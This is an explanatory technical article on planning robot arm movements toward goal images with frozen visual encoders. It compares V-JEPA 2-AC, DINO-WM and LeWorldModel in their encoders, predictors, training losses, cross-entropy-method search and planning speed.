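# Planning toward goal images with frozen visual encoders: V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and their limits

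## Background: how a robot can plan toward a goal image

In goal-image planning, a robot's operator supplies a goal image instead of instructions. The goal image is a photograph of the scene as it should look when the task is done, and a program searches for movements that will make the camera's view resemble it. Two recent systems do this with a vision network that researchers trained beforehand on general images or video and then left unchanged. A team at New York University and Meta published DINO-WM in November 2024 and tested it in simulation. Meta published V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls real robot arms, in June 2025.

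### One cycle of the loop

A Franka Panda, a table-top robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, stands at a table with a cup on it. One ordinary colour camera films the scene. The operator provides a single photograph of the gripper holding the cup as the goal. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) set real arms this task in *V-JEPA 2*, with no other description of the goal. The task requires precision because the easiest grip puts one finger inside the cup and pinches the rim, and an arm that is slightly off misses the rim.

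The cycle starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a set of numbers. The encoder in V-JEPA 2-AC divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into a grid of 256 small squares, or patches, and outputs 1,408 numbers for each patch. Together, these numbers are the image's embedding. The encoder processes the current camera view and the goal image separately, which gives the planner two embeddings to compare. Neither embedding contains labels such as "cup" or "gripper". Researchers describe anything that happens in this space of embeddings as "latent".

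The planner then draws candidate actions at random (800 at a time in the configuration that Assran and colleagues timed). Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. A cap keeps any single movement below about 13 cm. A second network, the predictor, takes the current embedding, the gripper's current position and one candidate action, and predicts the embedding that the next camera image would have if the arm made that movement. The arm stays still during these predictions. The encoder and predictor together make up the world model.

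The planner then scores each candidate by its latent distance, the difference between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal image. V-JEPA 2-AC sums the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, a total the V-JEPA 2 paper calls the energy. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) squares the differences instead. The cross-entropy method, a search procedure, keeps the best-scoring candidates, draws new ones around them and repeats this for several rounds before choosing an action.

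The arm carries out only that first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the robot plans again from that picture. Engineers call this model predictive control. It doesn't need very good predictions. If the predictor places the cup two centimetres too far to the left, the robot can correct the error using the next picture, before the arm has acted on it for long.

The planner can also use the predictor to evaluate several movements in sequence. It feeds each predicted embedding back into the predictor with the next action, and scores only the last embedding. This chain of predictions is a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the rollout horizon. In the timed configuration the horizon was one, which makes the planner greedy, meaning that it picks whichever movement brings the next image closest to the goal. This suits tasks in which every useful movement also makes the scene look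 more like the goal image. Picking up a cup and setting it down elsewhere is harder, because the arm may have to reach for the cup before the cup's appearance gets any closer to the goal image. For this task, Assran and colleagues did part of the planning themselves by choosing two subgoals, an image of the cup in the gripper and then one of the cup near its destination, to precede the final goal image. The system worked toward the three images for four, ten and four cycles respectively.

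### From predicted video to predicted embeddings

This planning loop predates both systems. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, trained a network on 50,000 pushes by ten robot arms to predict the coming video frames. Their robot sampled actions, kept the best, executed one and looked again. The user set the goal by picking a pixel on an object and the spot where it should end up, rather than by supplying a goal image. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, added goal images as one of several ways to state a task. Finn and Levine noted that earlier attempts to plan in embeddings toward a goal image had worked only on simple synthetic images or had not generalised to new objects. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as the centre of a general design for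 machine intelligence. In the description given in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), encoders process, for instance, a piece of video and its continuation, and a predictor learns to get from the first embedding to the second without producing pixels. DINO-WM adopted the prediction of embeddings but took its encoder from DINOv2, a network trained on still images. V-JEPA 2-AC used an encoder that Meta had trained on video in the JEPA manner. LeCun co-authored both papers.

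### Why predict embeddings and not pixels

Speed is the most practical reason to predict embeddings instead of video frames. A planner that evaluates thousands of candidates for every movement needs fast predictions. Assran and colleagues ran Cosmos, a video generation model, in the same planning loop on the same graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action, with 80 candidates in each of ten rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with ten times as many candidates, making it roughly 150 times faster per candidate. A full pick-and-place run with Cosmos would take more than an hour.

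The comparison shows that a large, general video generator of the kind available in 2025 was too slow for this loop, but the size of the slowdown does not apply to pixel prediction in general. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, while the predictor of V-JEPA 2-AC has about 300 million. Cosmos also generates its frames by diffusion, refining them repeatedly in its own compressed latent space. Assran and colleagues believed theirs to be the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had yet had much reason to make it fast. Finn and Levine's much smaller network predicted images and still replanned in real time in 2016.

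The second reason is that an encoder can leave unpredictable, irrelevant details out of the embedding, so the predictor doesn't have to guess them. Much of any scene consists of such details, and Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A network that predicts pixels has to predict them anyway. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains that when many futures are possible and the network can give only one answer, training pushes it toward their average, which is a blur.

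This argument applies better to V-JEPA 2-AC than to DINO-WM. The V-JEPA 2 encoder learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of videos, so its training favoured predictable content. DINO-WM's encoder, DINOv2, learned from still images, so it did not learn to leave out details because their future was hard to predict. Predicting embeddings also does not remove the averaging problem. If the gripper touches a cup that might slide or tip over, either outcome would matter and would show in the embedding. LeCun's proposal handles this with an extra input to the predictor that can be varied to produce different plausible outcomes. Neither V-JEPA 2-AC nor DINO-WM has such an input, so each predictor outputs one embedding per action, which is a compromise between the possible outcomes.

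Zhou and colleagues tested whether reconstructing pixels helps on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher shoves a T-shaped block into a given position. A predictor trained only on embeddings succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 80% for a version that also had to support image reconstruction. The difference is modest and comes from a single task, but it is consistent with the argument against reconstructing pixels.

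Pixel predictions are also hard to score. Ebert and colleagues found that if a planner compares the predicted and goal images pixel by pixel, the arm and its shadow dominate the total difference because they are large. The planner then moves the arm to its position in the goal image and ignores the small object that the task was about. Embeddings may reduce this problem, since they encode more than brightness and colour. But the latent distance in both systems still weights all patches equally, so an arm that fills many patches can affect the score more than a cup that fills a few.

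### Why freeze the encoder

Robot data are much scarcer than ordinary video. Meta trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. For the robot stage, Assran and colleagues used less than 62 hours of footage from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer Franka arms by remote control. The footage came with the gripper's position in every frame, from which the researchers computed the actions, but without labels for what the person was trying to do or whether it worked. That is little data for learning what cups, boxes and tables look like, but a more reasonable amount for learning how a movement changes an embedding that already describes them. Zhou and colleagues argue similarly for DINO-WM that perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data, and that learning it afresh in every new environment is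 inefficient and often impossible.

Freezing the encoder also prevents a failure that can occur when it is trained together with the predictor. If both are trained only for accurate prediction, the encoder can output the same numbers for every picture, which makes prediction perfect and the model useless. Dawid and LeCun describe additional training terms that force embeddings to stay informative. The robot stage needs no such terms when the encoder is frozen, because the predictor's targets cannot change.

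However, the encoder was never trained to capture what the task needs. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that such a world model is inherently limited by the information in its embeddings. If the encoder gives nearly the same embedding to a cup that the fingers grip firmly and a cup that they merely touch, the two scenes will have nearly the same latent distance to the goal, and no improvement to the predictor or the search will separate them. An embedding may also record differences that the robot can't correct. If a chair in the background has moved, the change counts toward the score even though no action of the arm can put the chair back.

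LeCun's original design included a "configurator", which was meant to prime the perception module for each task so that it would extract the relevant part of the scene. Meta AI's 2022 account left open how to build and train it. V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM have no configurator, and their encoders process every image in the same way, whatever the robot's task. This makes one model usable for many goals, but it leaves the goal image as the only way to specify what matters.

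### What "zero-shot" covers

Both papers call their planning zero-shot, meaning the system was not trained on the task. The papers differ a good deal in how much else was new to the system.

V-JEPA 2-AC ran on Franka arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in Droid. The researchers collected no training data from those robots, gave the model no reward and did not train it for a particular task. Meta AI's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) adds that the objects were also new, and that other general robot models usually need some data from the robot and place where they will work. However, the type of arm was familiar, because Droid was also recorded on Franka arms. The team also took goal images in the new laboratories and tried several camera positions before choosing one. "Zero-shot" here means that nobody adjusted the network's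 weights for the new setting. That is a real achievement for a robot that handles objects, but it does not mean the robot can work anywhere without setup.

In its main experiments, DINO-WM was tested in the same simulated environments it was trained in, with new starting positions and goals. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each environment, using 2,000 trajectories for a maze, 1,000 for a rope on a table and 18,500 for Push-T. In most of the environments the trajectories came from random actions, but those for Push-T, by far the largest set, were replays of expert demonstrations with noise added. The predictor never learned to imitate the experts, and the planner gets only the goal image at test time, so the paper's claim to work "without expert demonstrations" is correct in that sense. However, the demonstrations did supply the Push-T training data with the kind of contact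 between pusher and block that random movement seldom produces.

Zhou and colleagues also tested DINO-WM on rooms with the wall and door in positions absent from the training data, on two unfamiliar block shapes, and on a pile with fewer than half the usual number of particles. For the room test, they trained a new predictor on many wall positions, and for the block test, they trained one on four other shapes. Only the particle test reused a predictor trained on a single setup. DINO-WM's zero-shot claim therefore covers new goals and new variants of a familiar environment, but no experiment in the paper tests a predictor trained in one environment on a different one.

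## The frozen encoder and the learned predictor

In both systems, the encoder's original training determines what an embedding contains. The predictor can only learn how actions change it.

### What the encoders learned to keep

Meta trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder by hiding parts of videos. The procedure divides each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, then removes some of them. The encoder processes the remaining blocks. A second network, with 22 million parameters compared with the encoder's one billion, takes the encoder's output and the positions of the missing blocks and predicts the embeddings of those blocks. In the settings Assran and colleagues list, the hidden regions cover between 15% and 70% of the picture and last for the whole clip, so the network can't fill a gap by copying the same spot from a neighbouring frame.

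Written out, training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \|_1$$

$y$ is the complete clip and $x$ is the clip with blocks missing. $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $P_\phi$ is the small second network, and $\Delta_y$ is a set of learned placeholders that mark the missing blocks. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences over only the missing blocks. The targets come from $E_{\bar\theta}$, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow moving average of the encoder's own. The "sg" (stop-gradient) means that the prediction error does not adjust this copy directly. Together, the copy and the stop-gradient keep the encoder from giving every clip the same embedding. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing design in *LeWorldModel*, point out that theorists still have only a limited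 understanding of why this works.

Such training favours an object's shape or path of motion over fine texture that nothing else in the clip predicts. The choice of videos also matters. Something-Something v2, a set of clips filmed from the viewpoint of the person acting, makes up only 168 of the more than one million hours of video, but Meta drew 5.6% of the training samples from it. Another quarter of the samples were photographs, each repeated to make a 16-frame clip. This helped prepare the encoder for V-JEPA 2-AC, which encodes each camera frame on its own.

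DINOv2 learned from still images by self-distillation. In this method, a student network is trained to match the output of a teacher network as the two process different crops of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, much like the target copy in V-JEPA 2. Some patches are also hidden from the student, which must match the teacher's output for them. Because different crops of a picture must give similar outputs, the network learns to represent what the picture contains and ignore differences in framing. Zhou and colleagues chose DINOv2 because it does well at detecting objects, outlining them and estimating depth, all of which require spatial information. Maes and colleagues put its training set at about 124 million images, although the set's name, LVD-142M, suggests 142 million.

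Assran and colleagues compared the two encoders by freezing them and training a small classifier on their outputs. On Something-Something v2, where the classifier must distinguish movements, V-JEPA 2 reached 75.3% and DINOv2 50.7%. On ImageNet, which tests object recognition in photographs, DINOv2 led by 86.1% to 84.6%. The encoders had different training data, so the training method may explain only part of the gap. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the original V-JEPA, had already found that large image models fell short on tasks that depend on fine-grained motion.

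V-JEPA 2-AC cannot make full use of this strength. In the classification test, the encoder processed many frames together, so its output could describe movement directly. In the robot system, it processes one frame at a time, and a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. The predictor can infer speed during training by comparing successive embeddings, but Assran and colleagues' planning formula starts from the current embedding alone. The planner could therefore fail to distinguish a rolling ball from a resting one. Their experiments largely avoid this problem because the robot finishes each movement before planning the next, and the objects on the table stay still unless the arm moves them.

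The two embeddings also differ in size. V-JEPA 2-AC represents each image as a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, or 360,448 numbers in total. DINO-WM shrinks the image to 196 by 196 pixels and represents it as a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 384 numbers per patch, or 75,264 in total. Vectors of 384 numbers come from a much smaller version of DINOv2 than the 1.1-billion-parameter version in the classification test.

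### The V-JEPA 2-AC predictor

Each training example is a 16-frame clip from Droid, four seconds long at four frames per second. The researchers discarded recordings shorter than four seconds, which left about 62 hours of footage in about 23,000 trajectories. They used only the left of Droid's two side cameras, which affects where a user can put the camera later.

Every frame comes with the arm's state, seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Each action is the change in this state from one frame to the next, so a clip of 16 frames yields 15 actions, each covering a quarter of a second. An action is therefore what the arm did, which may differ slightly from what the human operator told it to do. This definition makes a failed attempt as useful for training as a successful one, because a gripper that closes on air is still a correct example of how closing the gripper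 changes the picture.

The predictor is a transformer with about 300 million parameters in 24 layers. A transformer works on a list of vectors, called tokens, and each layer updates every token with information from others through a process called attention. Each time step in V-JEPA 2-AC contributes 258 tokens: one for the action, one for the arm's state and 256 for the patches. The action, state and patch inputs have different lengths, so a separate learned mapping first converts each kind to vectors of 1,024 numbers. Another mapping converts the patch outputs back to vectors of 1,408 numbers, the format of the encoder's output.

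The attention is "block-causal": a patch can attend to the action, the state and all patches of its own and earlier time steps, but not later ones. Without this restriction, the network could copy the answer from the clip's later frames during training, since they are also in the input. The predictor outputs all 256 patches of the next frame's embedding at once, whereas a language model produces its tokens one after another.

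Training minimises the sum of two losses. The larger part of the work falls to the teacher-forcing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher-forcing}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \left\| P_\phi\big((a_t, s_t, E(x_t))_{t\le k}\big) - E(x_{k+1}) \right\|_1$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the frame at time step $t$, $s_t$ is the arm's state and $a_t$ is the action that follows. $E$ is the frozen encoder. $P_\phi$ is now the robot predictor, and $\phi$ are its weights, the only ones that training changes. The subscript $t \le k$ means that the predictor receives everything up to step $k$. Its output should match $E(x_{k+1})$, the embedding of the next real frame. $T$ is 15, so the loss averages 15 such predictions per clip. "Teacher forcing" means that the predictor always continues from real frames, even if its previous prediction was wrong. The term is unrelated to the teacher network in DINOv2.

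In a rollout, however, the predictor has to continue from its own output, which contains small errors of a kind that never occur in the encoder's embeddings. The rollout loss gives it some practice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rollout}}(\phi) = \left\| P_\phi(a_{1:T}, s_1, z_1) - z_{T+1} \right\|_1$$

Here $z_1$ is the embedding of a real starting frame, $s_1$ is the arm's state at that frame, and $a_{1:T}$ are the actions from step 1 to step $T$. The predictor runs $T$ times, with each output becoming the next input, and the loss compares only the final output with the real embedding $z_{T+1}$. Assran and colleagues set $T$ to 2 for this loss. The predictor is therefore trained to correct for errors in one earlier prediction of its own, within a span of half a second of robot time. It is not trained directly on longer chains, where errors can still build up.

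Sixty-two hours is a small data set for a network of this size, so training went over it many times. The schedule has 94,500 updates with 256 clips each, which comes to nearly 27,000 hours of video, or more than 400 passes through the footage. The researchers cropped and stretched each clip at random, which varies the framing but can't add objects or movements that the recordings lack.

### The DINO-WM predictor

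DINO-WM's predictor is also a transformer, but it has only six layers and about 19 million parameters. It takes the embeddings of the last three frames in the maze, two-jointed arm and block-pushing tasks, and of only the latest frame in the tasks with a wall, a rope or a pile of particles. In most environments each prediction jumps five simulator steps ahead, because neighbouring frames look so alike that a network could score well by predicting no change.

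DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC also differ in how they feed actions to the predictor. DINO-WM uses a small network to convert the action into a vector of ten numbers, then appends this vector to every patch of the embedding. Each patch then has 394 numbers, 384 for the image and ten for the action. If the robot's own position readings are available, DINO-WM appends them in the same way. V-JEPA 2-AC instead puts the action in a separate token, and the patches receive the information through attention.

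The training loss has a single term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \left\| p_\theta\big(\mathrm{enc}(o_{t-H:t}),\, \varphi(a_{t-H:t})\big) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

Here $o_t$ is the image at time $t$, and $o_{t-H:t}$ is the history of recent images, whose length is set by $H$. The actions $a$ follow the same notation. "enc" is the frozen DINOv2 encoder, $\varphi$ is the small network for actions, and $p_\theta$ is the predictor. The loss is the sum of squared differences between the predicted embedding and the real one. The inputs are always real frames, as in teacher forcing. DINO-WM has no counterpart to the rollout loss, so its predictor doesn't receive its own output as input until it is used for planning.

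When the future is uncertain, minimizing squared differences gives a different prediction from minimizing absolute differences. Suppose that a cup tips over in 70% of similar pushes and stays upright in the rest, and that the outcome can't be predicted from the recordings. The expected squared difference is smallest for a prediction 70% of the way from the upright embedding to the tipped one. The expected absolute difference is smallest at the median, which in this case is the embedding of the tipped cup. V-JEPA 2-AC's loss uses absolute differences, so in a simple case like this one it favours the more likely outcome and ignores the other.

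Zhou and colleagues tested the causal restriction on attention on Push-T, the block-pushing task. With the restriction, success rose from 76% with one frame of history to 88% with two and 92% with three. Extra frames help because they show how fast the block and pusher are moving. Without the restriction, success fell from 76% with one frame to 36% with two and 8% with three, because longer inputs let the network copy from more future frames in training, which aren't available at test time.

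The predictor still needs a lot of data, even though the encoder is already trained on images. On the same task, DINO-WM succeeded in 8% of trials when trained on 200 trajectories, 48% with 1,000, 72% with 5,000, 88% with 10,000 and 92% with 18,500.

DINO-WM can also include a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into pictures for people to look at. The decoder is trained separately and is not used in planning.

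| | V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | DINO-WM (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder training | Predicting embeddings of hidden video blocks | Self-distillation on still images |
| Embedding of one image | 16 × 16 patches × 1,408 numbers = 360,448 | 14 × 14 patches × 384 numbers = 75,264 |
| Predictor | About 300 million parameters, 24 layers | About 19 million parameters, 6 layers |
| Frames of history in training | Up to 15 | 1 or 3 |
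| How the action enters | As its own token, beside a token for the arm's state | As ten numbers appended to every patch |
| One prediction covers | A quarter of a second | Five simulator steps (one for rope and particles) |
| Training loss | Absolute differences, for one step and for a two-step rollout | Squared differences, for one step |
| Training recordings | Under 62 hours of real robot arms, for one predictor | 1,000 to 20,000 simulated trajectories for each predictor |

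### Patches or a single vector

Many vision networks can summarise a whole image in one vector, and planning with one vector would take much less computation. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues tested how much accuracy planning would lose with such a summary. They kept the design of DINO-WM but replaced its encoder with each of three alternatives. DINO CLS is the summary vector that DINOv2 outputs alongside its patch vectors. R3M is a small network trained on videos of people handling objects. ResNet-18 is a standard small image network, here trained on ImageNet. The table gives success rates for four tasks. For the rope and particle tasks it gives the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the final shape is from the goal shape, so lower is better.

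| Encoder | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | Rope | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| DINO CLS | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DINOv2 patches | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The encoders performed almost equally well in the maze, but patches did clearly better everywhere else. The success rates come from 50 trials each, so the 46-point gap on Push-T is far too large to be chance. The rope and particle results come from ten trials. Patches also did better in unfamiliar settings. With the wall and door in new positions, patches succeeded in 82% of trials and DINO CLS in 64%. With unfamiliar block shapes, both did poorly, with patches succeeding in 34% of trials and DINO CLS in 18%.

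DINO CLS is the most informative alternative because it comes from the same network with the same training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that compressing an image into one vector loses the spatial detail needed to handle objects. This is plausible because the layout of a patch grid records where things are. But the patches also contain 196 times as many numbers, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a grid from that of a larger embedding. DINOv2's summary vector also wasn't trained to record the exact angle of a block. The experiment shows that a general-purpose summary is a poor basis for planning, but it leaves open whether a single vector could work if its encoder learned from the task's own recordings.

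### Turning predictions back into pictures

People can't judge a list of 360,448 numbers by looking at it, so Assran and colleagues trained a decoder to turn V-JEPA 2 embeddings of Droid footage into images. They then applied it, without further training, to the embeddings that the V-JEPA 2-AC predictor produces. They chose a simple decoder that gives one fixed picture per embedding, because a generative decoder could have drawn a convincing cup from an embedding that contained only a vague one.

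In one example, the predictor received only a single starting frame and the actions from a real recording. In the decoded rollout, the arm moves while the background and a shelf stay in place. The gripper is closed around a cup, which moves with it. By the last frame, the predicted cup is slightly lower than the real one, a small example of errors building up over a rollout.

A second example compares two rollouts with the same movements, one with the gripper closed and one with it open. The cup moves with the arm when the gripper is closed and stays where it was when the gripper is open. The recordings had no labels about grasping, so the predictor must have learned this regularity from the footage and the arm's state. One of the state's seven numbers is the gripper's opening, and the predictor may have relied on it to tell the two cases apart. The example is therefore weak evidence that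 the encoder itself represents whether the fingers hold something, as the planner's score requires.

These are a few chosen examples, and the paper gives no error rate for them. DINO-WM does report measurements for its decoded rollouts, but they show that a predictor can produce good images and still plan badly. Zhou and colleagues used LPIPS, which uses a vision network to score how different two images look, so lower scores are better. On Push-T, the patch-based predictor scored 0.007, compared with 0.039 for DINO CLS and 0.063 for ResNet-18, which agrees with the planning results. In the wall environment, however, ResNet-18 scored 0.002, close to the patch-based predictor's 0.0016, but reached the goal in 12% of trials, compared with 96% for the patch-based predictor. This is probably because the moving agent takes up little of the image, so a prediction can put it in the wrong place and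 still look almost right. Even an accurate prediction is of little use if the latent distance hardly changes as the agent nears its goal.

### Better frozen encoders, and encoders that aren't frozen

One way to improve these planners is to pretrain a better encoder before freezing it. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) makes four changes to the V-JEPA 2 training recipe, and the most relevant one for planning adds visible patches to the loss. V-JEPA 2's loss counts only the hidden patches, so the outputs for visible patches only have to help predict the hidden ones and need not describe their own part of the picture precisely. A planner, however, always encodes complete images and compares them patch by patch. Including visible patches in the loss pushes each output to stay tied to its own place and moment.

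V-JEPA 2.1 also applies the training objective to several intermediate layers of the encoder, not only the final one. It has separate input stages for images and video, so an image no longer has to be formatted as a video. The fourth change is a larger model and more data. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that success at grasping with a real robot rose by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC. Such a large gain from a change in the encoder suggests that the embedding was limiting the earlier system. However, the figure reflects all four changes together, so it can't be credited to the treatment of visible patches alone.

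LeWorldModel (LeWM) trains a small encoder together with its predictor instead of keeping the encoder frozen. The training data are recordings from the environment where it will plan. The model has about 15 million parameters in total, and Maes and colleagues trained it on one graphics card in a few hours. It embeds each image as a single vector of 192 numbers, about 390 times smaller than DINO-WM's embedding.

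Training both networks together brings back the risk that the encoder gives every image the same embedding. LeWM prevents this without a slow-moving copy or a stop-gradient, by adding one term to the prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \| \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The vector $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted embedding of the next frame, $z_{t+1}$ is the real one, and $Z$ is the collection of embeddings in the current training batch. SIGReg projects the embeddings in $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and tests how far the distribution of values along each direction departs from a bell curve. If all embeddings were the same, the values along each direction would be identical and the penalty would be high. The weight $\lambda$, normally 0.1, balances the two terms. It is the only setting that needs tuning, while PLDM, an earlier method that also trains the encoder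 and predictor together, has six.

LeWM did better than DINO-WM on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, and on Push-T, even when DINO-WM received position readings on Push-T that LeWM lacked. The 2024 comparison had left open why DINO CLS did poorly. LeWM's results show that a single vector can be enough for precise pushing if the encoder learns from recordings of that task, so the poor results of DINO CLS reflect what its training made it keep more than the lack of a grid. The small embedding also makes planning up to 48 times faster, and with equal computing budgets LeWM was clearly ahead on both Push-T and OGBench-Cube, a simulated arm that moves a cube.

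With no limit on compute, DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWM on OGBench-Cube. Maes and colleagues suggest that the richer three-dimensional scenes make it harder to train an encoder from scratch, which is where pretraining should help most. LeWM also did worse than DINO-WM in Two-Room, the simplest of the four environments. This may be because LeWM's added loss term spreads the embeddings in all 192 directions, although only a few properties of the scene vary.

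LeWM also loses some detail. The researchers trained linear models to predict physical quantities from the embeddings. For the angle of the block in Push-T, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.979 for DINO-WM's encoder and 0.902 for LeWM's. With a more flexible model the gap nearly closed, at 0.995 against 0.990. LeWM still outperformed DINO-WM at Push-T, so making more information easy to read out doesn't necessarily help a planner. In decoded rollouts of the cube task, LeWM preserved the overall scene but lost finer details such as the angle of the gripper. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. This makes sense for tasks about position, but could be a handicap if reaching the goal image required telling a red block from a blue one.

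LeWM's larger drawback is its limited generality. All four of its test environments are simulations, and its encoder learns only from recordings of each environment. A new kitchen or set of objects would require new recordings that cover it, whereas the encoder in V-JEPA 2-AC needs none. Maes and colleagues propose pretraining on large, varied video collections as a next step, to reduce the data needed from each environment.

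## How the planner searches for actions

V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM choose actions by searching for a low latent distance to the goal image, also called the cost of a plan. They use similar costs and the same search procedure.

### What the planner minimises

In V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues define the cost of a plan as

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \left\| P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1$$

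The plan $\hat a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, where $T$ is the rollout horizon. Here $z_k$ is the embedding of the current camera image, $s_k$ is the arm's current state, and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image. The function $P$ performs the rollout and returns its last embedding. The double bars again mean the L1 distance, which is the sum of absolute differences.

DINO-WM squares the differences before adding them up. Zhou and colleagues write the cost as

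$$\mathcal{C} = \| \hat z_T - z_g \|^2, \qquad \hat z_t = p(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$$

$o_0$ is the current image, $o_g$ is the goal image, and the equation for $\hat z_t$ describes the rollout.

To minimise either cost, the planner searches for actions that bring the predicted embedding at step $T$ as close as possible to that of the goal image. Neither cost depends on the steps in between or includes a term for effort, speed or collisions, so a path that pushes a glass aside and back again scores as well as one that avoids the glass. The lowest cost the planner can reach is rarely zero, because the predictor makes errors and the background may no longer match the goal image. The planner therefore takes the lowest-cost plan it can find, without requiring the cost to fall below a fixed threshold.

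V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor takes the arm's state as an input, but the cost does not compare that state with a desired one. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) gives a more general cost with an optional second term, a weighted difference between the robot's predicted position readings and those at the goal. To use this term, the user has to supply the goal readings along with the goal image.

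The choice between absolute and squared differences affects which errors the planner tolerates. Suppose that slightly dimmer light shifts 1,000 of the numbers in an embedding by 0.1 each, and a misplaced cup shifts 50 numbers by 2 each. With absolute differences, each change adds 100 to the distance, but with squared differences, the light adds 10 and the cup adds 200. Squaring favours plans that remove a few large differences, which is often what a task with one small object needs. Terver and colleagues tested both and recommend squared differences (L2) for simulated navigation and for handling objects with a real robot. But they also trained their predictors with squared differences, so the result may not carry over to V-JEPA 2-AC, whose predictor was trained with absolute ones.

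### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein introduced the cross-entropy method (CEM) in 1997. It treats the world model as a black box that takes in a plan and returns a cost. In these planners it works as follows:

1. Set up a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) for each number in the plan. V-JEPA 2-AC starts with a mean of zero, which corresponds to not moving.
2. Draw a fixed number of candidate plans from these curves.
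3. Run the predictor on every candidate and compute its latent distance to the goal.
4. Keep the few candidates with the smallest distances and discard the others.
5. Compute the mean and the spread of the kept candidates, and use them as the new bell curves.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds.
7. Take the final mean as the plan, carry out its first action, take a new picture and start again from step 1.

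To illustrate how the search converges, suppose a gripper can move only left (negative) or right (positive). The best move is 6 cm to the right, but the planner is not given this value. It draws six candidates per round and keeps three. The latent distance is 40 at the best move and rises by 10 for every centimetre away from it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation for sampling | 0 cm, 5 cm | 5 cm, 2.4 cm |
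| Candidate moves (cm) | −6, −4, −1, 2, 5, 8 | 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 |
| Their latent distances | 160, 140, 110, 80, 50, 60 | 85, 65, 55, 45, 45, 65 |
| Best three moves (cm) | 2, 5, 8 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 |
| Their mean and standard deviation | 5 cm, 2.4 cm | 5.5 cm, 0.8 cm |

The first round found the right region and the second narrowed it, leaving the mean half a centimetre from the best move. A third round would draw about 95% of its candidates between 3.9 and 7.1 cm.

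The search uses the latent distances only to rank candidate moves. If every distance were ten times as large, the planner would keep the same moves. Badly scaled distances can therefore still lead to good actions, as long as better moves get smaller distances.

The method has a weakness when two very different moves are equally good. If an obstacle stands in front of the gripper, the best four candidates might be −5, −4, 4 and 5 cm. Their mean is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. The standard deviation stays large, at about 4.5 cm, so the next round still tries both sides, and the search will often shift toward one of them by chance. But the rounds may run out before this happens, and V-JEPA 2-AC outputs the final mean rather than the best candidate it has tried.

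DINO-WM's version differs in two details. It refits the covariance as well as the mean, which can capture that two numbers should change together, for example that a longer push should also go further to the left. It can also carry out several actions of a plan before taking a new picture.

### Settings and planning time

To choose each action, V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and keeps the best ten from each round. The rollout horizon is one step, which Assran and colleagues found sufficient for their tasks. Longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time.

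V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 8,000 predicted outcomes per action, in ten rounds of 800 candidates. This takes 16 seconds on a single RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. A pick-and-place run has 18 actions (four, ten and four for the three goal images), so planning the whole run takes nearly five minutes. Cosmos takes four minutes per action, or 72 minutes for the same run, and did no better than V-JEPA 2-AC on any of the tasks.

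| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 800 | 80 | 100 |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Candidates per plan | 8,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
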